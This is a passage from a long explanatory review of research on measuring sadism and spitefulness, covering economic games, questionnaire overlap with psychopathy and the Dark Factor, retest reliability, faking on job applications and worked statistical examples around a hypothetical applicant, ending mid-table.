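Levine fitted a model to results from several kinds of games. Each player in the model puts a positive or negative weight on other people's payoffs and adjusts it according to how altruistic he thinks they are. Zizzo and Oswald note that, with Levine's estimates, up to 86 percent of people could burn money. Levine's 20 percent therefore seems to be the group with the most negative weights, not everyone who would ever pay to harm someone.

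Kimbrough and Reiss measured harm that cost the person doing it nothing, and the percentage of people who count as spiteful depends on the cutoff. Of the 45 students who had an opportunity to be spiteful, 5 (11 percent) did the greatest possible harm every time, and 13 (29 percent) did so at least half the time. Six never did any harm. Just 14 of the 45 did no harm in at least half of their opportunities, although Marcus and colleagues describe the majority as behaving in a non-spiteful way.

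The one-sided games suggest a lower figure. Between zero and about 15 percent of players do harm when nobody has provoked them or can attack them. The narrow definition also requires a cost to the attacker. Attackers clearly had to pay in Abbink and de Haan's one-sided game, and nobody attacked. This is weak evidence that costly, unprovoked spite is very rare, because a small experiment could easily include no one who would do it.

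### Does the questionnaire predict paid destruction?

Gordon and Birney used a joy-of-destruction game to link the Spitefulness Scale to paid destruction. They recruited 113 people in Britain online, with an average age of 38 and almost equal numbers of men and women. Participants played the game first and then filled in the scale. Their scores predicted both whether they spent anything on destruction and, among those who did, how much they spent.

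This is useful evidence because the two measures have different weaknesses. Someone who exaggerates on a questionnaire for fun has to give up money to keep up the act in the game. But a sample of 113 is too small to establish how strong the relationship is. If the correlation in such a sample were .30, the 95 percent interval would run from about .12 to .46, or from very weak to quite strong. A study of this size also has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation only if that correlation is about .26 or higher.

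The result for the amount spent is even less certain, because it includes only those who chose to destroy. If 30 percent did so, as in the average experiment, that would be 34 people, and a correlation among them would have to reach about .34 to be statistically significant. Small studies that find significant results tend to overestimate the effect.

Even with a solid correlation, we could infer little about Ruth. Suppose the true correlation between spitefulness scores and the inclination to destroy is .30, and 30 percent of people destroy. About 38 percent of people in the upper half of scores would then pay to destroy the other player's money, compared with 22 percent in the lower half, so most high scorers would leave it alone.

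The order of the tasks may also have strengthened the relationship. A person who has just paid to destroy a stranger's money may find it harder to deny being spiteful, or may agree with the questionnaire items to make the choice seem reasonable. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving people the questionnaire several weeks before the game. They should also use a one-sided game, because someone who often expects others to attack might score high on the scale and destroy money in a two-sided game out of the same suspicion.

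## Checking what the scores mean: overlap with other traits and prediction of real harm

A high sadism score might show only that a person is psychopathic. The "jangle fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that two scales measure different things because they have different names. If sadism researchers have made this mistake, a sadism questionnaire would add little to what we can learn from a person's psychopathy score.

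### Two names for one trait?

Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, compared short scales of psychopathy and everyday sadism. From people's answers, they estimated a latent factor for each trait, meant to be free of measurement error, and found that the two factors correlated almost perfectly. The two sets of scales also had nearly the same correlations with other traits. Some core features of psychopathy correlated more strongly with the sadism scales than with the psychopathy scales.

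Short scales may miss what makes a trait distinctive. In *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant*, Blötner, Spormann and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the comparison with long scales in samples of 1,076 and 507 people. They got the same result and questioned whether everyday sadism is a separate trait. Blötner and Mokros worked on both studies, so this was not an independent check. In *Testing the distinction between sadism and psychopathy*, Bonfá-Araujo, Machado and colleagues (2025) reviewed 185 studies with 104,452 participants and also found substantial overlap.

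Still, a near-perfect correlation between latent factors doesn't make the questionnaires interchangeable. The latent correlations of .94 to .98 that Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues report come from these data, and the uncorrected correlations were only .47 to .70. The usual correction for random error divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities are .80, even the highest figure only rises to

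.70 / √(.80 × .80) = .875.

So the latent factors probably leave out more than random error. They may also leave out content that appears in only one questionnaire, such as the CAST's items about violent video games. If so, what all the sadism scales share is nearly the same as what all the psychopathy scales share, but a single scale with well-chosen items about enjoyment could still measure something distinct.

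Sadism and psychopathy also differed somewhat in their correlations with other traits. In the 2023 comparison, the differences were significant for 5 to 20 of 51 measures, depending on the questionnaires. The threshold was strict (*p* < .001), so chance would produce almost no such differences, although even a trivial difference can be significant in a large sample. Among North American students, psychopathy correlates more strongly than sadism with impulsiveness, risk-taking and manipulativeness, but most of the differences are small. Sadism is no more strongly linked than psychopathy to self-reported unprovoked aggression, which is surprising for a trait defined by the enjoyment of cruelty.

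### Overlap created by the questionnaires

Some of the overlap comes from how the items are worded. Wehner and colleagues measured psychopathy with a scale that includes the item "Payback needs to be quick and nasty", which a sadist might agree with because they enjoy the payback. Siamro and Jordan point out that five of the 12 items in one subscale of an empathy questionnaire also seem to measure everyday sadism, including one about enjoying hurting people if one could get away with it. A researcher who used this subscale to control for empathy would also remove some of the variation in sadism.

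The overlap can also grow because some people admit to bad behavior more frankly than others. If frankness correlates at .50 with each of two otherwise unrelated scores, the scores will correlate at .25 (.50 × .50).

Having clinicians rate psychopathy from interviews and files can reduce this problem. In a meta-analysis of 19 samples with 5,161 forensic patients, which Lobbestael and colleagues cite, psychopathy interview scores correlated at only .24 with sadism. The correlation was about the same for the emotional and manipulative side of psychopathy (.25) as for the impulsive and antisocial side (.26).

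The contrast between .24 and .94 exaggerates the effect of the method. The lower figure is not corrected for measurement error, and much of the forensic research concerns sexual sadism. Forensic patients may also differ less from one another in psychopathy than the general public does, which would lower the correlation. But these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Sadism and psychopathy probably overlap less than they appear to in questionnaires filled in at one sitting.

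### Does sadism predict anything extra?

Defenders of a separate sadism trait can point to studies, such as the eight laboratory studies by Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, in which sadism predicts harm even after researchers control for psychopathy. *Troll story* (Volkmer, Gaube and colleagues, 2023) describes other studies about online trolling, or provoking people on the internet for amusement. In some, only sadism and psychopathy predicted trolling when researchers entered all four dark traits into one regression. In an earlier study, sadism and Machiavellianism predicted enjoyment of trolling, but psychopathy did not.

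According to Wehner and colleagues, Pfattheicher and colleagues found similar results for vandalism, with direct sadism as the most influential predictor. Sadism scores have also improved predictions of cyberbullying and rudeness, but not of moral decisions.

As in the pill-bug experiment, these results are weaker evidence than they seem, because psychopathy scales are imperfect. Suppose that sadism and psychopathy are really a single trait, which correlates at .50 with harmful behavior. A sadism scale measures this trait with a reliability of .80 and a psychopathy scale measures it with a reliability of .70, close to the alphas of .71 and .76 in the studies by Volkmer and Wehner. The correlations would then be:

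- sadism scale and harm: .50 × √.80 = .447
- psychopathy scale and harm: .50 × √.70 = .418
- the two scales with each other: √(.80 × .70) = .748

The standardized effect of sadism, controlling for psychopathy, is

(.447 − .418 × .748) / (1 − .748²) ≈ .30.

A researcher who found this would probably conclude that sadism predicts harm beyond what psychopathy predicts, even though sadism is not a separate trait in this example. The sadism scale seems to improve the prediction only because it measures the same trait a second time. With 500 participants, the false effect would almost always be statistically significant, and a larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

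The researcher could use latent factors to correct for the errors, but two factors that correlate at .96 are very hard to separate. The standard error of each effect would be about 3.6 times as large as if the factors were unrelated (1/√(1 − .96²)), so the researcher would need about 13 times as many people to get the same precision.

Controlling for other traits can also reverse a trait's apparent effect. In the early work on trolling, narcissism correlated positively with trolling but had a negative effect once the other dark traits were added to the regression. What remains of narcissism after controlling for psychopathy and sadism may be little more than confidence. Wehner and colleagues warn about such effects and recommend looking at the simple correlations as well.

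### The Dark Factor

In 2018, the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that sadism, spitefulness, psychopathy and the other dark traits are expressions of one general tendency, the Dark Factor (D). People high in D pursue their own interests at other people's expense and find ways to justify it. According to *Dark Factor of Personality*, each trait emphasizes different parts of D and may add something of its own. Psychopathic people may hardly notice the harm they do, Machiavellian people may notice it but not care, and others benefit from the harm itself.

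In the payoff model, people who benefit from the harm itself put a negative weight on what others get, while people who don't notice or don't care may give it a weight of about zero. All of them could score high on D, so a high D score doesn't show whether Ruth would hurt Martin if she gained nothing else by it.

Researchers often study D with a bifactor model, which divides each answer into three uncorrelated parts:

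answer = *g* × D + *s* × specific trait + error

Suppose each item on a nine-item sadism scale has a loading of *g* = .6 on D and *s* = .3 on sadism alone. Squaring the loadings gives the shares of variation, so 36 percent of the variation in answers to an item comes from D, 9 percent from sadism alone and 55 percent from error. Adding up the nine items cancels out much of the error, so about 70 percent of the variation in the total comes from D, 18 percent from sadism alone and 12 percent from error. The total would have a high reliability of .88, but most of the reliable variation would come from D.

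Real data suggest that sadism is partly distinct from the other dark traits. The preprint *Is the Short Dark Tetrad really a tetrad?* compares nine models of answers to the SD4. The best model had separate specific factors for sadism and narcissism, but a single one for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. This counts against the claim that sadism is just psychopathy. But the designers of the SD4 tried to keep its sadism items from overlapping with the other traits, so other scales might not separate sadism as clearly.

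We can make a rough estimate for spitefulness from the results of Marcus and colleagues. Their scale correlated at .65 to .71 with callousness, so the two share 42 to 50 percent of their variation. Random error accounts for another 6 to 19 percent of the variation in spitefulness, depending on which alpha we use. That leaves roughly 30 to 50 percent that neither callousness nor error accounts for. The part separate from D is probably smaller, because D includes more than callousness.

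Bifactor models call for caution because they let every item load on two factors instead of one. This flexibility means they often fit well even when no single cause lies behind the answers. The preprint *Disentangling Sadism from schadenfreude as traits using latent construct modeling* shows how much results can depend on the method. Among 314 students, the best bifactor model made sadism a part of schadenfreude. An exploratory factor analysis, which lets the answers determine the groups, did not find this relationship and suggested four factors.

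A general factor may reflect how people answer as well as what they are like. If frank people admit to spite, cruelty and manipulation alike, a bifactor model will count some of their frankness as D.

The jangle fallacy is a concern for D as well as for the traits it is meant to unite, because D may be an old trait with a new name. Some personality questionnaires already measure Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, and people high in D tend to score low on it. In work included in a dissertation, Horsten (2023) and D's three proponents argue that D and low Honesty-Humility differ both in theory and in data.

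### Trolling, fires and violence

Hidalgo-Fuentes, González-Pérez and Martínez-Álvarez (2025), in *Relationship Between Online Trolling and Dark Tetrad Personality Traits*, combined the results of 24 articles with 14,044 participants from 11 countries. Sadism had the strongest correlation with trolling (.49), followed by psychopathy (.43), Machiavellianism (.31) and narcissism (.20). The results varied widely between studies. The researchers rated 13 of the 25 samples as at high risk of bias, and no sample had a response rate above 80 percent.

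A correlation of .49 is large, but most of the studies relied on people's reports of their own trolling. If frankness accounts for .25, as in the earlier example, about half of the correlation remains. The trolling items can also resemble sadism items. One widely used scale includes "Although some people think my posts/comments are offensive, I think they are funny." Someone who enjoys upsetting people should agree with this, so the correlation is partly a result of measuring sadism twice.

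Volkmer and colleagues list a study by Nitschinsk and colleagues that measured trolling both by questionnaire and by what people wrote in a chat room. Sadism and psychopathy both correlated with trolling on the questionnaire, but only sadism correlated with trolling in the chat room. This is better evidence for a separate sadism trait than many of the regressions, because it doesn't depend on controlling for psychopathy with an imperfect scale. But it is one study of a few hundred people at most, so the difference between the two traits could be due to chance.

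In their own experiment, Volkmer and colleagues included or excluded 1,026 people in an online task, then asked how much they wanted to troll someone right now. Being excluded generally made no difference, while sadism and psychopathy predicted a stronger wish to troll. The researchers suggest that neither trait may be much use for predicting low levels of trolling. How well the traits predict high levels matters more for finding dangerous people.

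The link seems weaker offline. Science Times (2022) describes research in which sadism correlated moderately with offline aggression and strongly with trolling. The same research linked sadism to partner violence, sexual coercion and cyberstalking. The gap may be real, because people can troll anonymously and at little risk. It may also arise because trolling questionnaires include items about amusement, which violence questionnaires usually lack.

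Self-reports of rare acts may also be unreliable. Wehner and colleagues put the lifetime rate of deliberate fire-setting in the general population at 1 to 1.3 percent, but 7 percent of the students in their study said they had done it. Students may set more fires than other people, but some may have misread the question or answered as a joke.

Official records avoid some of these problems. Quinapanta-Castro and colleagues cite estimates that as many as 75 percent of people who commit sexual homicide are sexual sadists, compared with 4 to 42 percent of sex offenders in general. Wehner and colleagues describe a study of offenders in which 18 percent of the men who had set fires had a sadistic disorder and another 18 percent had raised levels of sadism. Male fire-setters tended to be more sadistic than other male offenders, but female fire-setters were about as sadistic as other female offenders.

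However, these researchers started with people who had already committed crimes. Even if three-quarters of sexual killers are sadists, only a tiny share of sadists may ever kill anyone. To predict violence, we need to know what share of sadists become violent, which requires testing people first and then tracking what they do.

### What a correlation of .3 means for one person

Once we allow for shared method, .30 is a plausible guess at the correlation between sadism scores and cruel conduct. Suppose that this is the true correlation, that scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, and that Ruth's score is two standard deviations above average. We would then expect her conduct to be .30 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations crueler than average. The standard deviation around this estimate is √(1 − .30²) = 0.95, almost as large as the standard deviation of 1 in the whole population. The 95 percent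 range runs from about 1.3 standard deviations below average, which would make Ruth kinder than nearly nine people in ten, to 2.5 above it, which would make her crueler than 99 in 100.

| Correlation | Average scorer is among the cruelest 10% | Someone with Ruth's score is among the cruelest 10% | Someone with Ruth's score is among the cruelest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 10% | 18% | 2.5% |
| .30 | 9% | 24% | 3.5% |
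| .50 | 7% | 37% | 6% |

A correlation of .30 is useful for predictions about groups. Of 1,000 people with Ruth's score, about 240 would be among the cruelest tenth of the population, compared with 100 if they were picked at random. A large company could use this to decide which departments most need a program against bullying. But the odds are still about three to one that Ruth herself is not among the cruelest tenth. These figures are approximate because real cruelty is less evenly spread than a bell curve implies.

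### People with power over others

Participants in the trolling studies were about 28 years old on average, and most samples contained more women than men. The fire-setting study used students. These studies also measured traits and conduct at about the same time, so they don't show whether someone's score today would predict how they treat subordinates in ten years.

To find out, researchers would have to test people in or near senior posts, promise that employers will never see the scores, and then follow formal complaints, disciplinary findings and court records for years. The correlation could be stronger than among students, because a manager has more chances to be cruel and less reason to fear the victims, or weaker, if organizations have already refused to promote the most obviously cruel people.

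Such a study would have to be very large. If 1 percent of managers committed a documented act of serious cruelty within ten years, a study of 1,000 managers would include about ten such managers, too few for a precise estimate. The records would also miss many cases, because employees may be afraid to complain about a manager who can fire them.

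## Checking whether scores last over time

Suppose an employer tests Ruth today and plans to rely on the result for ten years. In that time, Ruth may move from near the top of her group to the middle. If many people changed rank like this, the retest correlation would be low. The whole group may also become kinder with age, which would change the average score even if everyone kept the same rank. Finally, Ruth's score may have been wrong on the day she took the test, and the margin of error around a single score shows how likely that is.

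A group's average score can change independently of how its members rank. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* followed 244 medical students for six years. Their average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, which is a large change, and the correlation between their first and last scores was .50. A change that everyone shares doesn't affect the correlation, so it would have been the same without the rise. The average also can't show how many students changed rank.

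### Retest correlations for the questionnaires

The clearest figure for sadism comes from Liu and colleagues (2023), who gave a Chinese version of the Short Dark Tetrad to 195 undergraduates twice, four weeks apart. The sadism scores correlated at .78. With a sample of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .72 to .83. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of .78 would mean only about 54 percent of the people in the top tenth were still in it four weeks later.

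But scores bunch near the minimum, as they do on other sadism questionnaires. In another sample of 725 Chinese students, the average was 8.8 and the lowest possible score was 7. The retest correlation therefore probably depends heavily on a small number of higher scorers.

The other sadism scales have less retest evidence. The abstract of Buckels's *The psychology of everyday sadism* (2018) calls the retest reliability of the CAST "excellent" but gives no figure. *A Test of Three Sadism Measures* compared the SSIS, VAST and ASP in 443 people, but assessed their reliability by internal consistency, which requires only one sitting. There seems to be no published retest correlation for any of these three scales, or for the Spitefulness Scale of Marcus and colleagues. This is a serious gap because sadism and spitefulness are, by definition, lasting traits.

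Studies of related traits give some idea of what to expect. Dragostinov and Mõttus (2022), in *Test-Retest Reliability and Construct Validity of the Brief Dark Triad Measurements*, retested 500 people on the Dirty Dozen and the Short Dark Triad, two short questionnaires about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They also cite a Spanish study with a longer interval between tests. Crysel and Webster (2018), in *Schadenfreude and the spread of political misfortune*, retested 28 students on a scale with separate items for harmless and malicious schadenfreude. The last row of the table covers the six-item questionnaire for politicians, which Maier and colleagues gave twice to election candidates.

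| Questionnaire | What it measures | People | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Dark Tetrad (Chinese) | Sadism | 195 | 4 weeks | .78 |
| CAST | Sadism | – | – | "Excellent", no figure |
| SSIS, VAST, ASP | Sadism | – | – | Apparently none |
| Spitefulness Scale | Spitefulness | – | – | Apparently none |
| Schadenfreude scale | Malicious schadenfreude | 28 | 4 weeks | .84 |
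| Short Dark Triad | Psychopathy | 500 | 12 days | .85 |
| Dirty Dozen | Psychopathy | 500 | 12 days | .80 |
| Dirty Dozen (Spanish) | Psychopathy | 112 | 6 months | .59 |
| Politicians' questionnaire | Several dark traits | 106 | 17 months | .62 |

These figures vary between samples as well as between retest intervals. In *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad*, the retest correlation was only .63 for psychopathy but .84 for Machiavellianism in the same people. The Chinese figure for sadism may therefore not apply to other groups, such as British managers.

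A scale's alpha is a poor substitute for a retest. Dragostinov and Mõttus found a median retest correlation of .84 for their six scales but a median alpha of only .76. They explain that each item also measures something stable of its own, which alpha counts as error. Alpha can also be too high, because a passing bad mood may affect all the answers at once. The malicious schadenfreude items had an alpha of just .51 at the first sitting but a retest correlation of .84. With 28 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .68 to .92.

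Retests can also make a scale look better than it is. After 12 days, some people will remember their earlier answers and repeat them. If someone understates her cruelty by the same amount both times, her scores will also look perfectly reliable.

Over longer intervals, real change and random error both lower the correlation. Random error should lower long- and short-interval correlations by about the same factor, so dividing the first by the second gives a rough estimate of how stable the trait itself is. For psychopathy on the Dirty Dozen, the six-month correlation was .59 and the 12-day correlation was .80, which gives about .74. This suggests that some people's psychopathy changed relative to others' within six months, unless the Spanish participants in the six-month study answered less carefully than the people in the 12-day study.

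### How far to trust one score

The standard error of measurement turns a reliability into a margin of error for one person:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose a sadism scale has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a retest reliability of .75, and Ruth scores 65. The standard error of measurement is 10 × √(1 − .75) = 5, so the 95 percent band extends about 10 points (1.96 × 5) either way. Ruth's true score could be anywhere from about 55, which is higher than about 69 percent of people, to about 75, which is higher than about 99 percent.

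The true score of someone who scores 65 is more likely to be below 65 than above it. More people have true scores nearer the average than at the extreme, so a score of 65 is more often raised by error than lowered by it. With a mean of 50 and a reliability of .75, the best estimate of the true score is 50 + .75 × 15, or about 61, with a range from about 53 to 70.

Suppose Ruth takes the test again after six months of coaching and scores 55. Both scores contain error, so the standard error of the difference is 5 × √2 = 7.1, and her score would have to change by about 14 points before we could rule out chance at the usual level. The ten-point drop is therefore weak evidence that the coaching worked, and it doesn't show that her first score was a false alarm.

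Which reliability we use in the formula depends on what we want to know. To estimate how sadistic Ruth is today, we need the reliability from a retest after a week or two, when few people will have changed. Predicting how sadistic she will be when she becomes a director requires a correlation over several years, and hardly any such data exist for sadism.

### Do people become kinder with age?

Older adults score lower on spitefulness than younger adults, which could mean that people become less spiteful as they age or that the older generation was always less spiteful. Researchers must follow the same people over time to find out which is true.

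Braig, Gonzalez Avilés and Neyer (2024), in *Codevelopment of the dark triad and depressiveness from emerging adulthood to midlife*, followed 5,127 Germans aged 22 to 46 for up to four years. Machiavellianism and psychopathy declined slightly. Average Machiavellianism fell from 1.76 to 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 0.07 standard deviations. Narcissism was lower in the older age groups but did not clearly decline within individuals during the study. The age gap may come partly from differences between generations, or the decline may be too slow to detect in four years.

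Some people changed more than these small averages suggest. People differed in how their psychopathy and narcissism changed, and those whose dark traits fell also tended to become less depressed. The study can't show whether one change caused the other, but the link is a reason to be careful with a score from a bad period in someone's life. Only 29 percent of the participants completed all three surveys, although they had started with about the same dark-trait scores as the rest.

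Ingo Zettler, one of the three psychologists who proposed the Dark Factor (D), led an earlier four-year study of adults aged 18 to 65. According to Braig and colleagues, some dark traits declined less with increasing age among people up to about 45, and narcissism fell more in men than in women. Longitudinal work on D includes *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, which reports four studies with more than 2,500 participants in total. D and low Honesty-Humility shared about 66 percent of their variance but differed in which aversive traits they accounted for over time. We can't tell from these results how stable Ruth's level of D would be.

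Long-term studies of sadism and spitefulness are scarce, and Braig and colleagues measured neither trait. If sadism is as stable as psychopathy, an employer shouldn't expect Ruth to grow out of it in a few years.

### Why games and tasks often rank people badly

Kimbrough and Reiss reported that most people in their auctions were consistently spiteful or consistently harmless "over time", which meant over 16 rounds of bidding in one experiment. This consistency shows that the bids were not random, but it doesn't show that spiteful bidding lasts. A student who was in a bad mood that afternoon, or who misunderstood the rules, could have bid the same way in all 16 rounds and differently a month later.

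Tasks that use deception are harder to repeat with the same people. A student who has learned that Muffin the pill bug survived can't take the grinder test again believing that the machine kills bugs. A researcher could switch to another task, but if the results differed, it would be unclear whether the student had changed or the tasks measured different things. Money games don't have this problem, but there seem to be no published retest correlations for the joy-of-destruction game either.

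Results from other fields suggest that behavioral tests of sadism and spitefulness may not give stable scores. In 2018, Craig Hedge and colleagues described a "reliability paradox" in which classic attention and self-control tasks produce strong average effects but often fail to rank individuals consistently. In 2019, Ayse Zeynep Enkavi and colleagues found that questionnaires about self-control had much higher retest reliability than behavioral tasks.

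The explanation is that reliability depends on how much people differ:

reliability = true variance between people / (true variance between people + error variance)

In a hypothetical noise task, provocation makes nearly everyone turn up the volume, by three levels on average. The true increases differ between people with a standard deviation of only 0.5, while the error in measuring each person's increase has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 participants, the standard error of the average is about 0.11, so the experiment would detect the effect practically every time. The similarity of people's reactions makes the average effect easier to detect, but it also lowers the reliability to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = .20, so a ranking of the participants would be mostly chance.

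The increase in volume is even less reliable than the two scores used to calculate it. Subtracting one score from the other removes what they have in common, such as a general liking for loud noise, but leaves the errors in both. If each score has a reliability of .80 and they correlate at .60, the reliability of the difference is (.80 − .60)/(1 − .60) = .50.

Researchers can make a task more reliable by repeating it. If one choice to destroy money has a reliability of .20, the average of ten choices would have a reliability of about .71, provided the errors were independent. Ten choices made in the same hour are affected by the same mood and misunderstandings, so it would be better to spread them over several weeks.

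### Weak correlations between unreliable measures

The correction for random error also works in reverse. Written this way, as the attenuation formula, it gives the correlation that researchers should expect to observe with unreliable measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose spitefulness and the tendency to destroy money really correlate at .50. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .61 and the game has a reliability of .50, researchers should expect to observe

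.50 × √(.61 × .50) ≈ .28.

Researchers would need about 98 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .28, compared with about 29 for a correlation of .50. A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a game is poor evidence that the two measure different traits.

The same formula can make a weak correlation look strong if researchers guess a low reliability. If they guessed .30 for the game instead of .50, the observed .28 would become an estimated true correlation of about .65. They therefore need to measure reliability with a retest before applying the formula. The correction also doesn't help in judging Ruth, because an employer has only her actual score, with its errors, and must base any prediction on .28.

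### Scores from before someone gained power

The closest evidence on powerful people comes from Maier and colleagues, who surveyed candidates after Berlin's 2021 election and again after the 2023 rerun, about 17 months later. The same candidates had to run again because the city's constitutional court annulled the first election over irregularities. The surveys produced complete answers from 106 people. Maier and colleagues know of no other study that has asked politicians about their personality more than once.

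The average score rose only slightly between 2021 and 2023, from 2.54 to 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, but many candidates' scores changed much more. The changes had a standard deviation of 0.59, so we would expect about 95 percent of them to lie between a fall of 1.1 points and a rise of 1.2. The retest correlation was .62. If scores were normally distributed, about 40 percent of the candidates in the top tenth in 2021 would still have been there in 2023.

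Maier and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of .755 and call the reliability "substantial" to "almost perfect". The .755 seems to be the reliability of the average of a person's two scores, since averaging two scores that correlate at .615 gives a reliability of .76. For someone who has taken the test only once, the relevant reliability is the correlation itself, about .62.

The study doesn't test how power affects people. Both surveys came after an election, nearly half the candidates belonged to small parties with no seats in parliament, and the researchers did not compare winners with losers. The questionnaire has no sadism items, and its one spitefulness item is about accepting a small harm to punish someone who deserved it.

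Scores from decades ago may be a poor guide to someone's personality now. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* compared teachers' ratings of adolescents with ratings of the same people in old age, by themselves and others, and found no significant positive correlations. Using a model that allowed for the change of raters, it did find some stability, above .2, in conscientiousness and steadiness of mood. In most careers the gap is shorter than 63 years, but we would still learn very little about a future head of government from a school report.

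No study seems to have measured people's sadism or spitefulness both before and after they gained power. Even if their scores stayed the same, their behavior might change. Ruth could be just as spiteful after a promotion but do more harm once she no longer fears Martin.

A better study would test all the candidates before many close elections, then test winners and losers again a year later. The losers would show how much scores change without power. This study would need far more people than the Berlin study. With 106 candidates split evenly into winners and losers, and scores as unstable as in Berlin, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of power only if the effect were about half a standard deviation or larger.

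## When people fake good answers

Psychologists use the term "faking good" for answering so as to appear to have less of an undesirable trait. Someone who tells the same lie each time can get the same score for ten years. Sadism questionnaires are easy to fake, because a job applicant needs no training to see which answer to "I enjoy physically hurting people" an employer would prefer, and anyone who strongly rejects every such statement gets the lowest possible score. Researchers also developed most dark-trait questionnaires with people who had nothing at stake, as *The Measurement Invariance of the Short Dark Triad* points out, so the published norms come mostly from people with little reason to lie.

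### How far people can move their scores

In the usual experiment, some people answer honestly and others answer as if they were applying for a job. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, randomly assigned 834 psychology students to rate either themselves or a friend. Some rated honestly, some as if for a job they (or the friend) really wanted, and some as if for a job they hoped to avoid. None of the scales measured sadism or spitefulness, but several measured related traits. The table shows the self-ratings. Its last column, calculated from the averages, compares the drop in scores with the largest possible drop, which would occur if everyone gave the lowest answers.

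| Dark Triad scale | Honest average | "Look good" average | Shift in standard deviations | Share of the possible drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, four items | 1.87 | 1.33 | −0.85 | 62% |
| Psychopathy: antisocial | 2.32 | 1.59 | −1.16 | 55% |
| Machiavellianism, four items | 2.21 | 1.71 | −0.62 | 41% |
| Psychopathy: callous | 1.66 | 1.47 | −0.30 | 29% |
| Psychopathy: egocentric | 1.84 | 1.67 | −0.27 | 20% |

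Walker, Double and colleagues (2022), in *How much can people fake on the dark triad?*, combined earlier experiments and found that psychopathy scores fell by an average of 0.40 standard deviations when people tried to look good and rose by 1.88 when they tried to look bad. One reason for the difference is that honest scores are already near the bottom, so they have much more room to rise than to fall.

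Sadism scores have even less room to fall. The first students to take the VICE's affective sadism scale scored so close to the minimum that their average would have fallen by only 0.58 standard deviations if they had all chosen 1, the lowest answer, for every item. A small average shift is therefore poor evidence that a sadism scale is hard to fake, because most people already score low and the average would change little even if the few high scorers hid their sadism completely.

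This matters for the best evidence on sadism itself, which comes from *Development of Dark Tetrad Research Forms for the U.S. Air Force* (Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wrote new scales for all four dark traits. After discarding hundreds of people whose answers made no sense, they compared 504 online workers who answered honestly with 478 who imagined applying for their dream job. The fakers scored significantly lower on sadism, but the difference was much smaller than the rise in their scores on desirable traits, which was 0.63 to 0.74 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the dark scales showed "reasonable resistance to faking good", but they did not consider how far the scores could have fallen.

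In *Fake Good in the Dark Tetrad* (2026), Dinić and Bošković had the same 104 Serbian adults fill in the Short Dark Tetrad (SD4) twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. Their sadism and psychopathy scores fell when they faked. Dolan (2026), in *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good*, notes that 87 of the 104 were women, whose honest sadism scores probably left little room for a drop. No one seems to have published a faking experiment with the Spitefulness Scale.

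People who fake good answers lower their scores on some dark traits but raise them on others. Narcissism scores rose in both studies, presumably because self-confidence looks good in an applicant. In the experiment by Walker and MacCann, scores on one long Machiavellianism questionnaire rose by 1.42 standard deviations, probably because many of its items are about planning and hard work. An employer who used a total score for all the dark traits might therefore see little change, even if applicants had hidden their cruelty and exaggerated their confidence.

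Faking can also make a scale look more reliable. In the Air Force project, the alphas of the dark scales ran from .63 to .76 among honest respondents and from .87 to .93 among fakers. Drasgow and colleagues suggest that fakers ignored the details of each statement and answered as an ideal employee would. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* describes lower reliability as the usual result of faking. Still, a high alpha among applicants doesn't show that they were honest.

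### Real applicants

These experiments show how much people can fake when told to. Real applicants may fake less, perhaps because they worry about getting caught or are honest. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate by König and colleagues that 32 percent of American job applicants exaggerate their good qualities.

Suppose the same share of applicants hid their psychopathy, each lowering their score by the 0.85 standard deviations in the table, and everyone else answered honestly. The average would fall by only 0.32 × 0.85 = 0.27 standard deviations. Nearly a third of the scores would be badly wrong, but an employer who looked only at the average might conclude that faking was a minor problem.

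The clearest data on the consequences of faking concern ordinary traits such as conscientiousness. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues compared 80 pairs of samples, each with one honest group and one group of applicants or people told to fake. On average, the correlations between personality scores and the outcomes they should predict were at least .05 higher in the honest groups. A drop of .05 would remove a quarter of a correlation of .20.

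The loss could be worse for sadism, because an applicant gains more by hiding cruelty than by hiding a little untidiness. The loss may also depend on what people are applying for. In *People “fake-good” on personality self-reports more strongly in a job context*, 231 people exaggerated many of their ordinary traits more for an imagined employer than for an imagined date. No experiment has tested how much people fake when they have the chance to run a government or a large company.

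### Why the ranking changes

People lower their scores by different amounts when they fake, so an employer can't correct for faking just by lowering the cutoff. The table shows five invented candidates on the SD4's sadism scale, where totals run from 7 to 35. For comparison, the 751 people in *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad* averaged 16, with a standard deviation of about 5.

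| Candidate | Honest score | Everyone fakes equally | Ruth fakes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Martin | 23 | 20 | 22 |
| Clara | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Amir | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Joan | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

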